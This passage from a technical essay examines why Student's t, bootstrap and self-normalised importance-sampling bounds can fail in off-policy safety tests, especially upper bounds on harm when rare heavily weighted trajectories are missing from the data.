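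Their worst case works the same way as a missing weight. One unit has a huge outcome if treated and an ordinary one if not. If it is treated, the interval is wide and contains the true effect. If it is not, the huge outcome never appears in the data, and the interval is narrow and misses the true effect. With 20,000 units, a fifth of them treated, the simulated coverage was 19.8%, almost exactly the chance that this unit was treated. In an importance-sampling test, this chance corresponds to the probability that the old policy's data include a decisive rare action. That probability, and with it the coverage, can be far below a fifth.

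A dominant unit doesn't always reduce coverage this much. In data from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, one person out of 5,477 accounted for about a third of the variation in medical spending that remained after adjustment. Chen and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes with simple models and redrew the groups 100,000 times. Coverage was about 95% with equal groups and between 92.5% and 93.7% when a fifth of the people received free care. But in simulations with a tail index of 1.8, equal groups and independent errors, coverage averaged 97% over 200 populations and was only 48% in the worst one.

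### A recent method that relies on the normal approximation

New methods for evaluating policies still use intervals of this type. DR-PPI, introduced in *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025), trains a generative model on the old policy's data, uses it to simulate the new policy, and averages the simulated returns. It then corrects the model's bias with the reweighted returns of real trajectories. The 95% interval is the corrected estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors.

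Mandyam and colleagues prove that, if the weights are bounded, the coverage is at least 95% in the limit as the numbers of real and simulated trajectories grow. The weights in the 20-step example are also bounded, yet the upper t bound fails a quarter of the time with 100,000 trajectories. Mandyam and colleagues defend the normal approximation because policy values are bounded and averaged over many starting states. But the correction averages weighted returns, and the largest weight, not the largest return, sets their upper limit. They also suggest Student's t as an easy replacement for small samples, which would widen the interval by about 1% with 100 trajectories.

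In practice they sometimes limit the largest weights to √n, which shortens the tail but adds a bias that their proof leaves out. In their experiments, DR-PPI covered the true value in 96% to 98% of runs in four settings: inventory control, a sepsis simulator, a simulated running robot and hospital records. This is encouraging, but three of the settings had only 50 runs each and the robot had 25. A method with a true coverage of 82% would match the robot result, 24 out of 25, almost one time in 20. The intervals were also wide. In the inventory task their average length was 1,951, while the true value was about −429. Since the reported coverage is two-sided, it doesn't show how often the upper or the lower end alone was wrong.

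## Which side fails: lower bounds on reward and upper bounds on harm

In the 20-step example, the upper t bound on harm failed in most data sets, while the lower t bound almost never failed. The danger of missing large weights therefore depends on which bound a safety test uses.

If returns are never negative, trajectories missing from the data could only have added to the average. Their absence usually lowers both the estimate and the lower bound, so a test on reward tends to reject good policies. In a test on harm, their absence also lowers the estimated harm, but there a low estimate makes the policy look safe.

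Missing trajectories can make negative returns look less severe, just as they can with harm. If a program loses a point for every step it takes, missing trajectories leave out losses, so the average moves up towards zero and a lower bound on the return can be far too high.

Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, build their analysis on this asymmetry. They study problems with one decision per record and rewards between 0 and 1. An average of nonnegative values cannot fall below zero, so all its extreme values are high. For n independent nonnegative values X, a standard inequality limits the probability of a shortfall of ε or more:

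P(average ≤ E[X] − ε) ≤ exp(−nε² / (2E[X²]))

The inequality requires only that X² have a finite average, so X doesn't need a maximum. Gabbianelli and colleagues therefore treat the two tails separately and advise against two-sided inequalities for reweighted data, "at least as long as the rewards are positive".

Shortfalls can be common even when the lower tail is light. In the 20-step example with 100 trajectories, the average weight falls from 1 to about 0.04 in more than half of the data sets, and the inequality allows a probability of up to 99.8% for a fall to 0.04. Overshoots are rare but can be enormous. A shortfall can never exceed the true value, but that limit offers little protection in a test on harm, where the worst possible error is to estimate a large harm as zero.

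### A rare harmful action

Suppose β takes a harmful action with probability 0.001 and π takes it with probability 0.5. The action causes a harm of 1 and the only alternative causes none, so π's expected harm is 0.5. The importance weight is 500 for the harmful action and about 0.5005 for the harmless one.

The probability that the harmful action never occurs in 500 trials is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. When it never occurs, every weighted cost is 0, so the average, the standard deviation and the upper t bound are all 0. A test with a cost limit of 0.01 would then pass a policy that does harm half the time.

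The tester could instead score the same records by a return of 1 − cost and compute a lower bound on the expected return. If the harmful action doesn't appear in the records, every weighted return is 0.5005, so the lower bound is also 0.5005. The implied upper bound on the cost is 0.4995, which is still below the true cost, but only by 0.0005.

| Harmful actions in 500 trials | Share of data sets | Upper t bound from weighted costs | Upper bound from rescored data |
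|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 0 | 0.4995 |
| 1 | 30.3% | 2.6 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 4.3 | 0.504 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 5.8 or more | 0.505 or more |

With the original scoring, the upper bound on harm is far too low when the harmful action is absent from the data, and useless when it is present, because no policy's harm can exceed 1. The rescored bound is close to 0.5 in every row. But both bounds are wrong in the same data sets, so both have an actual error rate of 61%.

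### What the test assumes about missing data

Rescoring works because the weights should average 1. If C is the cost, the rescored estimate is

1 − average of w(1 − C) = average of wC + (1 − average of w)

The last term is 1 minus the average weight, which rescoring adds to the harm estimate. Here the average weight is 0.5005, so the estimate rises from 0 to 0.4995.

*High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) gives a general version. The tester subtracts a constant ξ from each return or cost before weighting it, then adds ξ back to the final bound. This doesn't change the expected value, but it shifts the estimate from a particular data set by ξ times the amount by which the average weight falls short of 1. In effect, the test assigns the value ξ to whatever is missing from the data. ξ should therefore be the largest possible value for an upper bound and the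 smallest for a lower bound, so a two-sided interval needs two different estimates. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (2022) uses the same construction for rewards R between 0 and 1. Its lower bound comes from wR, and its upper bound is one minus a lower bound on w(1 − R).

A tester can inadvertently choose a different ξ by the way they write a constraint. Suppose the cost limit is 0.1 and the test passes a policy if the upper bound on the average of w(C − 0.1) is below zero, which sets ξ to 0.1. When the harmful action is absent, every value is about −0.05, and the policy passes.

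Rescoring also helps when β can never take the harmful action. The harmless action then has a weight of exactly 0.5. The upper bound from weighted costs stays at 0 however many trials the tester collects, while the rescored bound is 0.5, the true cost.

Rescoring may cause a harmless policy to fail the test. If every trajectory in the 20-step example has a cost of 0, the upper bound from weighted costs is 0, which is correct. After rescoring, each weighted return equals its weight. In a data set of 100 trajectories without large weights, the lower bound on the return is then about 0, and the upper bound on the cost is about 1. The data contain no evidence about most of what π would do, so the upper bound has to allow for the maximum cost there.

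### Shifting returns in practice

To obtain an upper bound from a method designed for lower bounds, Thomas considers subtracting each weighted return from its maximum. He advises against this for importance sampling and recommends negating and shifting the returns before weighting them. With Student's t, shifting the weighted values does not change the bound. In the rare-action example, the largest weighted cost is 500. If the harmful action is absent from the sample, every weighted cost is 0, so subtracting each from 500 gives 500, and the implied upper bound on the cost is still 0. A shortfall in weight can affect the result only if the shift comes before the weighting.

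In preliminary experiments for *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) found that bootstrap lower bounds from reweighted returns were overconfident unless they first rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. One of their two tasks was Mountain Car, with a reward of −1 per step and at most 100 steps. In the other, a program steered around cliffs and received negative rewards that depended on its distance from the goal, with a large penalty for a fall. They give no error rates for the unscaled returns, so the size of the problem is unclear.

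They offer two explanations, that rescaling reduces the variance and that, because most weights are close to zero, it makes the estimate tend to fall below the true value instead of above it. The second is more dependable because the change of direction holds in both examples, while the reduction in variance does not. Rescaling cuts the standard deviation of the weighted values from about 15.8 to 0.016 in the rare-action example, but it raises the variance from 0 to about 19,800 for the harmless policy in the 20-step example.

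The new policy in their version of Mountain Car reached the goal in about 35 steps. Suppose every trajectory had a return of −35 and the data had an average weight of 0.04, as in a typical data set from the 20-step example. The unscaled estimate would be −1.4, as if the car reached the goal almost at once. Rescaling returns from [−100, 0] to [0, 1] turns −35 into 0.65, so the estimate becomes 0.026. That is −97.4 on the original scale, close to the worst possible result. The whole difference comes from adding 100 to each return, because dividing by the range changes only the units.

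A common variant, per-decision importance sampling, multiplies each reward only by the action ratios up to that step. Rescaling the total afterwards cannot prevent large negative estimates, because large weights have already multiplied the negative rewards. Thomas found that this estimator could fall far below zero even when the returns lay between 0 and 1. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the individual rewards.

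Shifting individual rewards causes another problem when trajectories have different lengths. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* requires the tester to extend shorter trajectories to full length with rewards of zero, so that the amounts added and subtracted cancel on average. In Mountain Car, adding 1 to every reward of −1 makes it 0, so without the extra steps every trajectory would have a return of 0, however quickly the car reached the goal. The shift raises the reward for each extra step from 0 to 1, so the return is higher when the car reaches the goal sooner.

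### How often a bound fails and by how much

Coverage counts every error equally, whether the bound misses by 0.0005 or by 0.5. To see why the sizes differ, suppose the data lack a set of trajectories that has probability q under β and p under π. The remaining trajectories are then slightly too common in the data, by a factor of 1/(1 − q). With nonnegative returns, the missing set can raise the expected estimate only through this factor, but it can lower an estimated harm by almost p.

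The gap is likely only if the old policy's probability q is small. With 500 trajectories, the data have at least a 5% chance of missing the whole set only if q is about 0.6% or less. Nothing similar limits p. In the rare-action example, q is 0.001 and p is 0.5, which is why one error is a thousand times larger than the other.

Thomas separates errors by whether they could lead to a bad decision. He counts an ordinary error when a lower bound exceeds the new policy's expected return, and a severe error when it exceeds the expected returns of both policies. Severe errors matter most when the test is used to decide whether the new policy improves on the old one. In the rare-action example, the negative cost is −0.5 on average under π and −0.001 under β. A lower bound of 0 exceeds both, so 61% of data sets produce a severe error. After rescoring, the expected returns are 0.5 and 0.999. The lower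 bound of 0.5005 exceeds only the first, so the severe error rate is 0.

A small error can still matter if the limit on harm is small. Suppose β takes the harmful action with probability 0.001, as before, but π takes it with probability 0.0009 and the cost limit is 0.0005. The policies are almost identical, and no weight exceeds 1.0002. In the 61% of data sets that lack the harmful action, the rescored upper bound on the cost is about −0.0001, so the test passes π even though it causes almost twice the permitted harm. Rescoring prevents large errors about how dangerous a policy is, but Student's t still cannot certify a harm rate far below 1/n, where n is the number of trials.

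### When heavy tails do make a t test cautious

Thomas states that the t test tends to be too conservative when the data have a heavy upper tail, which he says is common for weighted returns. This holds under two easily overlooked conditions. The test must use a lower bound, and the weighted returns themselves, not just the weights, must have a heavy upper tail.

The rescored data in the rare-action example meet only the first condition. The largest weight is 500, but it belongs to an action with a return of 0, so the weighted returns never exceed 0.5005. A few of them are much lower than the rest, which gives a skewness of about −32. Negative skewness reverses the sign of the correction to the t bound, and the lower bound errs with probability greater than δ, although rescoring makes the errors small.

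The second condition is most plausible when a search chose π because π favours trajectories with high returns. The digital marketing task in Thomas's experiments at least has nonnegative rewards, since a click earned 1 and anything else earned 0. A limit on complaints from the same users would require an upper bound, so Thomas's statement would not cover it.

Some constraints need both an upper and a lower bound. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* considers bounding how much a patient's outcome would vary under a new insulin controller, as part of judging the controller's potential for harm. For a return G, the variance is E[wG²] − (E[wG])², so an upper bound on it needs an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second. Missing weights make the estimates of both terms too small. Underestimating the second term raises the variance bound, which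 is cautious, but underestimating the first lowers it, so the bound may be too low.

If G is replaced by the cost from the rare-action example and the harmful action is absent, t bounds give an upper limit of 0 on the variance, whose true value is 0.25. Shifting the first term by its maximum raises the limit to 0.4995. The paper also caps the limit at the largest possible variance, a quarter of the squared range of returns, which lowers it to 0.25 here.

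Methods that use a learned model can fail on either side. If a method weights only the differences between actual returns and the model's predictions, missing weights leave the model's errors uncorrected. Which side fails then depends on whether the model overestimates returns for actions that are rare in the data. In their Mountain Car model, Hanna and colleagues assumed that an action missing from the data for some state left the car where it was. This pessimistic default plays the same role as setting ξ to the worst possible value, and it made their lower bounds on that task more conservative.

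## Bootstrap intervals and self-normalised weights

Student's t uses the same critical value for every data set of a given size. The bootstrap estimates a critical value from the data, so it can allow for skewness, which causes the t bound's largest error. Testers often also self-normalise the estimate, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. Thomas combines self-normalisation with the BCa bootstrap in his approximate tests. Both changes help when the data contain the large weights. Without those weights, the bootstrap interval is still too narrow, and self-normalisation can centre it in the wrong place.

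### Three intervals from one set of resamples

To bootstrap an average, a program draws n values at random, with replacement, from the n weighted returns and computes their average X̄*. Some trajectories appear several times in a resample, and each has about a 37% chance of not appearing. The program repeats the draw many times, often 2,000. The tester then uses the variation of X̄* around X̄ to estimate the variation of X̄ around ρ(π), which the tester cannot observe.

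The percentile interval uses the resampled averages directly. The program sorts them and takes the 5% quantile as the 95% lower bound and the 95% quantile as the upper bound.

The bootstrap-t interval resamples the t statistic. For each resample, the program computes T* = (X̄* − X̄) / (s*/√n), where s* is the standard deviation of that resample. The quantiles of T* replace those of Student's distribution:

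L = X̄ − (1 − δ quantile of T*) × s/√n

U = X̄ − (δ quantile of T*) × s/√n

If the data are right-skewed, T* has a long lower tail, so the upper bound moves further from X̄ and the lower bound moves closer.

BCa goes back to the sorted averages but changes which quantiles it reads off. Its bias correction, z₀, estimates how far the median of the estimate lies from the true value, in standard errors. The program finds the share of resampled averages below X̄ and converts it to a standard normal quantile, so z₀ is 0 if exactly half lie below. The acceleration, a, estimates how fast the standard error grows as the true average grows. It comes from the original data, not the resamples. The program leaves out one trajectory at a time, records the change uᵢ in the average, and computes

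a = Σuᵢ³ / (6 × (Σuᵢ²)^1.5)

For an average, this is the skewness of the sample divided by 6√n. If z is the normal quantile of the original level, −1.645 for a 95% lower bound, BCa uses the level

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)))

With 100 values from an exponential distribution, z₀ and a are both typically about 0.033. This raises the lower bound from the 5% quantile to the 6.7% quantile, and the upper bound from the 95% quantile to the 96.5% quantile.

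### The case for the bootstrap

Skewness causes a coverage error in one-sided t bounds that shrinks like 1/√n. Bootstrap-t and BCa remove this error by reproducing the skewness of the data. The remaining error shrinks like 1/n, so quadrupling the sample size divides it by four instead of two.

*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) relies on a theorem of Hall and Mammen that assumes light tails, specifically a finite twelfth moment. For two normal policies with the same mean, the weights meet this condition only if the new policy's variance is less than about 9% above the old one's. Bounded weights always meet it, but the theorem describes the error only as n grows and doesn't give the sample size at which the faster rate begins.

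Owen also collects formulas for two-sided 95% intervals. With κ for the skewness and K for the kurtosis, both 0 for normal data, the approximate coverage errors are 0.058/n times these quantities:

Student's t: 0.14K − 2.12κ²

Bootstrap-t: −2.84K + 4.25κ²

BCa: −2.63K + 3.11κ² − 3.35

A negative result means undercoverage. Skewness lowers the coverage of the t interval and raises the coverage of the two bootstrap intervals, while kurtosis has the opposite effects. The bootstrap intervals therefore do better than t on skewed data and worse on symmetric data with heavy tails. BCa also has a constant negative term, so it undercovers even when the data are normal.

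### Owen's comparison at small n

Owen tested these intervals on samples of 2 to 20 values, with 10,000 data sets at each size and 2,000 resamples per data set. He also tried versions of bootstrap-t that multiply each observation by a random weight instead of counting how often it appears in a resample. One uses weights from a beta distribution, which are often close to zero but never equal to it. Another, "double-or-nothing", gives each observation a weight of 0 or 2. For ten values from an exponential distribution, whose mean is 1, the nominal 95% intervals performed as follows:

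| Interval | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Double-or-nothing bootstrap-t | 98.8% | 4.70 |
| Ordinary bootstrap-t | 94.2% | 1.87 |
| Beta-weighted bootstrap-t | 93.1% | 1.52 |
| Student's t | 90.0% | 1.33 |
| BCa | 87.7% | 1.17 |

The formulas predict coverage of 95.0% for ordinary bootstrap-t, 90.5% for Student's t and 91.1% for BCa. The first two predictions are close, but BCa covers less often than predicted. One reason is that every resampled average lies between the smallest and largest values in the data, so the BCa interval cannot extend beyond them.

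The ranking changed on symmetric data. With normal data, ordinary bootstrap-t had roughly the right coverage, while BCa clearly undercovered. With the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution on four degrees of freedom, the t interval was by far the best. Every version of bootstrap-t except double-or-nothing undercovered, and BCa's coverage was barely above 90% at a sample size of 20. The hardest case was the lognormal distribution, which had a skewness of 6.2. The t interval and BCa both undercovered severely, and the versions of bootstrap-t that can leave an observation out had the best coverage.

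Owen concludes that BCa is unsuitable as a general method for the average of a small sample. In the gamma simulation of Thomas and colleagues, BCa lower bounds had an error rate close to 5%. These results need not conflict, because Owen counted errors at both ends, and with data skewed to the right most of them probably fall at the upper end, which the gamma simulation did not examine. Owen's result is therefore more relevant to a tester who needs an upper bound on harm. Even his lognormal case is much less skewed than the 20-step example, where the weights have a skewness of about 730.

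### Weights that no resample can contain

The justification for the bootstrap depends on the sample having roughly the same skewness as the distribution it came from. Resamples contain only values from the data, so a weight missing from the data is missing from all 2,000 resamples. Sample skewness also cannot exceed about √n, a limit reached when one value is much larger than all the others. In the 20-step example, the skewness of a sample of 100 trajectories is at most about 10, and even with 100,000 trajectories it is at most about 316.

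Consider a data set of 100 trajectories from that example with one weight of 2.16, four of 0.24, seven of 0.027 and the rest below 0.003. This is typical of the 55% of data sets that lack the large weights. If every trajectory has a cost of 1, the true expected cost is 1, and the 95% upper bounds are approximately:

| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Student's t | 0.07 |
| Percentile | 0.08 |
| BCa | 0.11 |
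| Bootstrap-t | 0.2 |

Bootstrap-t responds most strongly to the skewness visible in the sample. More than a third of resamples omit the weight of 2.16, which makes both X̄* and s* small, so T* can fall below −7. The resulting bound is about three times the Student's t bound but only a fifth of the true cost.

The same weakness is more severe for the rare harmful action. In 61% of data sets with 500 trials, the action never occurs, so every resample consists of zeros and every bootstrap upper bound is 0. If the action occurs once or twice, at least 13% of the resamples lack it. Those resamples have an average below X̄ and no spread, so T* is minus infinity and the bootstrap-t upper bound is infinite. The bootstrap-t bound is therefore 0 in 61% of data sets and infinite in another 38%. Owen also found infinite intervals in ordinary count data, with samples of up to 19 values. His beta weights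 avoid them because they never remove an observation entirely, but they cannot add an observation that is missing from the data.

### Lower bounds lose their safety margin

When weighted returns have a long upper tail, their skewness keeps the t lower bound's error rate below δ. The BCa bootstrap corrects for this skewness by raising the bound, which brings the error rate closer to δ. This removes the t bound's margin for error, so the error rate exceeds δ if BCa raises the bound too far.

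Suppose the rare action is beneficial instead of harmful, with a return of 1, and the alternative earns 0. The true expected return is 0.5, and each occurrence in 900 trials adds 500/900, or 0.56, to the estimate. If the action occurs three times, the estimate is 1.67 and the t lower bound is 0.08. BCa uses roughly the 10% quantile of the resampled averages when half of those equal to X̄ are counted as below it. Only 5% of resamples lack the action, so this quantile comes from a resample with one occurrence, and the lower bound is 0.56.

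That bound is wrong, and three or more occurrences happen in 6.3% of data sets. The t bound exceeds 0.5 only with five or more occurrences, which happen in 0.2% of data sets. BCa's error rate is therefore slightly above the nominal 5%, whereas Student's t was almost never wrong. BCa's error rate rises and falls with n because the number of occurrences is a whole number, and there is no proof that it stays below δ.

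### Infinite variance and smaller resamples

When the weights have infinite variance, the ordinary bootstrap remains unreliable even in large samples. Krishna Athreya proved in 1987 that, for a tail index between 1 and 2, the distribution of resampled averages does not converge to the true distribution of the average. It remains random however large the sample is, because it still depends on the few largest values in the sample. The largest value continues to account for a substantial part of the average's variation, whereas with finite variance the effect of any single value eventually becomes negligible. The resamples show only what happens when that particular value appears zero, one or more times.

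The standard remedy is to draw smaller resamples. In the m-out-of-n bootstrap, each resample contains m values, where m grows with n but m/n tends to zero. With 10,000 trajectories and resamples of 500, the data contain about 20 values as large as the largest in a typical sample of 500. Different resamples then include different extreme values, much as fresh samples would, and the method becomes consistent.

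An average of 500 values varies more than an average of 10,000, so the tester has to rescale the result by a factor that depends on the tail index, which the tester rarely knows. Resampling the t statistic avoids this because its limiting distribution needs no rescaling. The tester still has to choose the resample size m, and theory specifies only how fast m should grow with the sample size. If the variance is finite, small resamples also lose the fast convergence that was the reason to use the bootstrap. The method is again consistent only in large samples, so it offers little protection to a tester with 50 trajectories.

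### Two uses in reinforcement learning

Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, set out when a bootstrap interval is valid for the direct method, which estimates from the data how the environment responds to each action and then calculates the new policy's return in the estimated environment. Their proof holds only as the sample size grows, and it requires bounded rewards and sufficient data coverage. Coverage is sufficient if every state-action pair the new policy can reach has a probability in the data above some fixed positive number. They show that a limit on the ratio of the new policy's visit frequencies to those in the data is not enough, and add that continuous problems almost never meet the stronger condition.

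They call the bootstrap's validity with importance sampling "straightforward", because the estimate is an ordinary average. This is correct for large samples with finite variance, but Athreya showed that the bootstrap is not valid when the variance is infinite. They also warn that the interval generally undercovers at any finite n, because the variation among resamples tends to be smaller than the true variation. With one record, all resamples are identical and the interval is a single point.

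Kostrikov and Nachum measured coverage on Frozen Lake, a small grid task with random moves, using 200 data sets per setting. Their bootstrap interval reflects the resampled errors around the estimate and does not use BCa's acceleration. The direct method's coverage was far too low below 50 episodes and approached the nominal level as the data grew. Importance-sampling intervals mostly had coverage far too low or far too high, whether they used the bootstrap, Student's t or concentration inequalities.

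To widen the intervals, they added two copies of each record to the data, one with a higher reward and one with a lower reward. Shifting the rewards by a quarter of their standard deviation brought the direct method's coverage close to the nominal level, usually slightly above it. They suggest this technique might also help other estimators. It would not help importance sampling when the harmful action is missing from the data, because all the recorded costs are then 0, so their standard deviation and the added noise are also 0.

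In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) use a different bootstrap for environments that change over time. They reweight each past trajectory to estimate how the new policy would have performed in that episode, fit a trend to these estimates and extrapolate it. They reject Student's t for the forecast because it assumes normal errors with equal variances. Data from several old policies have unequal variances, and importance weights make the errors skewed and heavy-tailed. They also note that t intervals converge more slowly.

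Ordinary resampling does not suit a trend either, since it would treat the episode numbers as random. Chandak and colleagues therefore use the wild bootstrap, which keeps every episode in place:

1. Fit the trend and record the error of each episode.
2. Multiply each error by +1 or −1, chosen at random with equal probability.
3. Add the new errors to the fitted trend, fit the trend again and compute a t statistic for the new forecast.
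4. Repeat, and use the quantiles of these statistics in place of Student's.

This handles unequal variances well, because each episode keeps an error of its own size, but it doesn't handle skewness well. A random sign turns a large positive error into a large negative one half of the time, so the artificial errors are symmetric even if the real ones are not. This removes the skewness that gave the bootstrap its advantage over t. Owen describes other multipliers, due to Mammen, that have a skewness of 1 and would preserve the skewness of the errors.

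Chandak and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the nominal level as the number of episodes grows, and they acknowledge that it is not guaranteed for any finite number. In their simulated recommender system with changing user interests, 3.6% to 7.1% of updates were harmful, against a target of 5%. A test that ignored the changes had rates of 12% to 20%, so the wild bootstrap clearly helped with drift. But these rates measure how often harmful updates passed the test, not how often the bounds were wrong, and they do not show how well the interval performs when weights are missing.

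### A moving target

Self-normalisation changes the estimate itself:

estimate = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of the observed returns, so it cannot lie outside their range. If every trajectory in the 20-step example has a return of 1, the estimate is 1 even when the large weights are missing. Self-normalisation is equivalent to setting the constant ξ from the previous section to the weighted average return of the observed trajectories, which assigns that return to the missing ones. This makes the estimate more stable, but unlike the worst-case choice of ξ, it gives no protection when the missing trajectories are worse than the observed ones.

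The estimate is also biased. With one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is R₁, the return of a trajectory that the old policy produced. Its expected value is ρ(β), whatever the new policy is. As trajectories accumulate, the average weight approaches 1 and the estimate approaches ρ(π). With the rare harmful action, whose expected cost is 0.001 under β and 0.5 under π, the expected value of the estimate changes with the number of trials:

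| Trials | Expected value of the estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.28 |
| 5,000 | 0.47 |

An interval can therefore miss the true value even if its width is right. With 500 trials, an interval whose width exactly matched the estimate's variation would still be built around an estimate that averages 0.28, when the true value is 0.5. If the weights have finite variance, the bias shrinks like 1/n and the width like 1/√n, so the bias eventually becomes negligible relative to the width. At smaller n, BCa's z₀ can't correct the bias when the harmful action is missing from the sample, because all the weights are then equal and the resamples show no bias.

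### Improvement tests and fixed thresholds

Suppose the old policy has an expected return of 0.7 and the new one 0.5. With few trajectories, the self-normalised estimate will usually be near 0.7. If the test requires an improvement on the old policy, the threshold is 0.7, and a reasonably wide interval around 0.7 has a lower bound below it, so the test correctly rejects the new policy. If the new policy is better than the old one, the bias lowers its estimated return, which only makes the test more cautious.

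With a fixed threshold of 0.6, the same bias is dangerous. An estimate near 0.7 with a narrow interval clears the threshold, so the test passes a policy whose expected return is only 0.5. In effect, the tester has confirmed that the old policy was good enough. In his guide to selecting a method, Thomas has the user decide whether a lower bound on the larger of the two policies' expected returns is acceptable. Such a bound is acceptable for an improvement test, where only a severe error can let a worse policy pass.

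In Thomas's digital marketing task, the old policy had a click rate of 0.00432 and the new one about 0.00496. A self-normalised estimate of the new policy's rate, from 100,000 trajectories, was 0.00484. This lies between the two rates, as expected if the estimate is biased towards the old policy's rate, but one data set cannot separate bias from chance.

The estimate does not always move directly from one value to the other, however. Suppose trajectories come in three kinds, with these probabilities and returns:

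| Trajectory | Under β | Under π | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98999 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Success | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Disaster | 0.00001 | 0.65 | 0 |

The expected return is about 0.505 under β and 0.325 under π, so the new policy is clearly worse. In 99% of data sets with 1,000 trajectories, no disaster appears. Successes then receive most of the normalised weight, and the self-normalised estimate is typically about 0.93. The usual interval around this estimate is narrow, so π passes even a test for improvement over β. Dividing by n instead of by the sum of the weights would give about 0.325, the correct value, because disasters have a return of 0 and their absence doesn't change the weighted sum of returns. The average weight of about 0.35 would reveal the problem, but only if the tester checked it before normalising.

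Self-normalisation also removes the benefit of rescoring, which had limited errors on harm. Replacing a cost C with a return of 1 − C changes the self-normalised estimate to exactly one minus its former value. When the rare harmful action is missing from the sample, the estimated return is 1 and the implied harm is 0, the same as without rescoring. With unnormalised weights, rescoring gave an upper bound on harm of 0.4995.

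### A lower bound that includes the bias

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a lower bound that accounts for both the variation and the bias of the self-normalised estimate at every sample size. For any x of at least 2, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x),

ρ(π) ≥ B × (estimate − ε) − √(x/(2n))

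where any negative value, in the bracket or overall, counts as 0. An x of about 3.7 gives 95% confidence. The last term allows for chance in which situations the data contain. The margin ε allows for variation in the weights, and it grows when a few of them dominate the sum. B, a number between 0 and 1, corrects for the bias. It is close to 1 when the policies are alike and falls as they diverge.

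The important difference from the bootstrap is how the tester calculates B and ε. Kuzborskij and colleagues assume that the old policy's probabilities are known for every action in every recorded situation. A program can then draw new actions from the old policy and compute their weights. These simulated data sets include actions missing from the log, so the calculation does not depend on a large weight having appeared in the log.

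The rare harmful action shows the effect when the harmless action has a return of 1 and the harmful one has a return of 0. If the harmful action is missing from 500 trials, the self-normalised estimate is 1 and bootstrap intervals have no width. B alone, at about 0.53, would bring the bound close to the true return of 0.5, but ε is above 1.5, so the bound is 0 and the policy cannot pass. The bound is valid and correctly reflects that these data contain almost no information about π. However, it needs a great deal of data to become useful, since a typical lower bound would still be only about 0.1 with 50,000 trials.

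The theorem applies only when each record consists of a single decision, records are independent, and exactly one action in every situation earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. Kuzborskij and colleagues point out that classification tasks have this form, since only one label is right. A treatment lasting many steps does not have this form, and its later states depend on how the patient responds to earlier actions. Even a tester who knows both policies perfectly therefore cannot simulate the missing weights without a model of the patient.

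## What coverage studies have measured

A coverage study uses a simulator to measure how often bounds fail on realistic tasks. Researchers run the new policy many times and treat its average return as the true value (Hanna and colleagues, for instance, used a million trajectories per task). They then generate a data set with the old policy, compute the bound and check whether it lies on the wrong side of the true value. They repeat this with fresh data, and the share of wrong bounds estimates the actual error rate.

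A coverage study gets the true value by running the new policy itself, so weights missing from the data cannot distort that value. The study can therefore detect failures that effective sample size and the other warning signs miss. However, its result holds only for the policies, number of trajectories and side of the bound tested.

### What 100 trials can show

If a bound has a true error rate p, the error rate measured in m trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). At a true rate of 5%, this is 2.2 percentage points with 100 trials and 1.1 with 400. Five wrong bounds in 100 trials give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 1.6% to 11%. With 20 wrong bounds in 400 trials, the interval is about 3% to 8%.

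The same noise can make a sound bound look bad. A bound with a true error rate of 5% makes nine or more errors in 100 trials about 6% of the time. If a plot shows ten sample sizes, each with its own data, the chance that at least one has an observed error rate of 9% or more is almost one half. A single high point is therefore weak evidence of undercoverage, and a curve that stays high over many neighbouring sample sizes is much stronger evidence.

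These studies offer almost no help for a safety test that needs δ = 0.001. A bound with exactly that error rate would make at least one error in about one in ten studies of 100 trials. A bound with an error rate of 1%, ten times too high, would still make no errors in 37% of such studies. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.001 would take about 3,000 trials without an error. Estimating a rate of 0.001 with the same relative precision that 100 trials give at 5% would take about 5,300.

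Good coverage at δ = 0.05 doesn't imply good coverage at δ = 0.001 either, because skewness distorts the far tail more. For 400 observations with a skewness of 2, the value for an exponential distribution, the first-order skewness correction puts the error rate of the upper t bound at 6.1% when the nominal rate is 5%, an excess that a study with 400 trials could easily miss. When the nominal rate is 0.1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, more than double. The bootstrap has a further problem at this level, because with 2,000 resamples the percentile lower bound is the second smallest resampled average and so depends on just two resamples.

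A study can detect the worst failures without estimating coverage precisely. In the 20-step example, the upper t bound fails in 87% of data sets with 100 trajectories, so ten trials would be enough to reveal a serious problem. Whether a study finds such a failure depends mainly on whether it tests the bound that fails.

### Lower bounds in Thomas's three tasks

Thomas measured the error rates of 95% lower bounds on the four-by-four grid, Mountain Car, and a simulator of online advertising built from a large company's data. He ran 100 trials at each sample size, from about ten trajectories to 10,000, and compared ten combinations of estimator and bound. Most of the combinations used a per-decision form of importance sampling whose values cannot be negative.

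With this estimator, Student's t and BCa had error rates of about 5% on the grid, and sometimes higher. The results were similar on Mountain Car, where the old policy took 28 steps on average to reach the goal and the new one took seven.

These results are encouraging for lower bounds on returns that cannot be negative. They are weaker evidence on whether the t bound is cautious, as theory suggests it should be when weighted returns have a long upper tail. With only 100 trials, it is hard to tell an actual rate of 2% from one of 5% at a single sample size. The gamma simulation had a million trials, enough to show a small excess over 5%, but it did not use importance weights.

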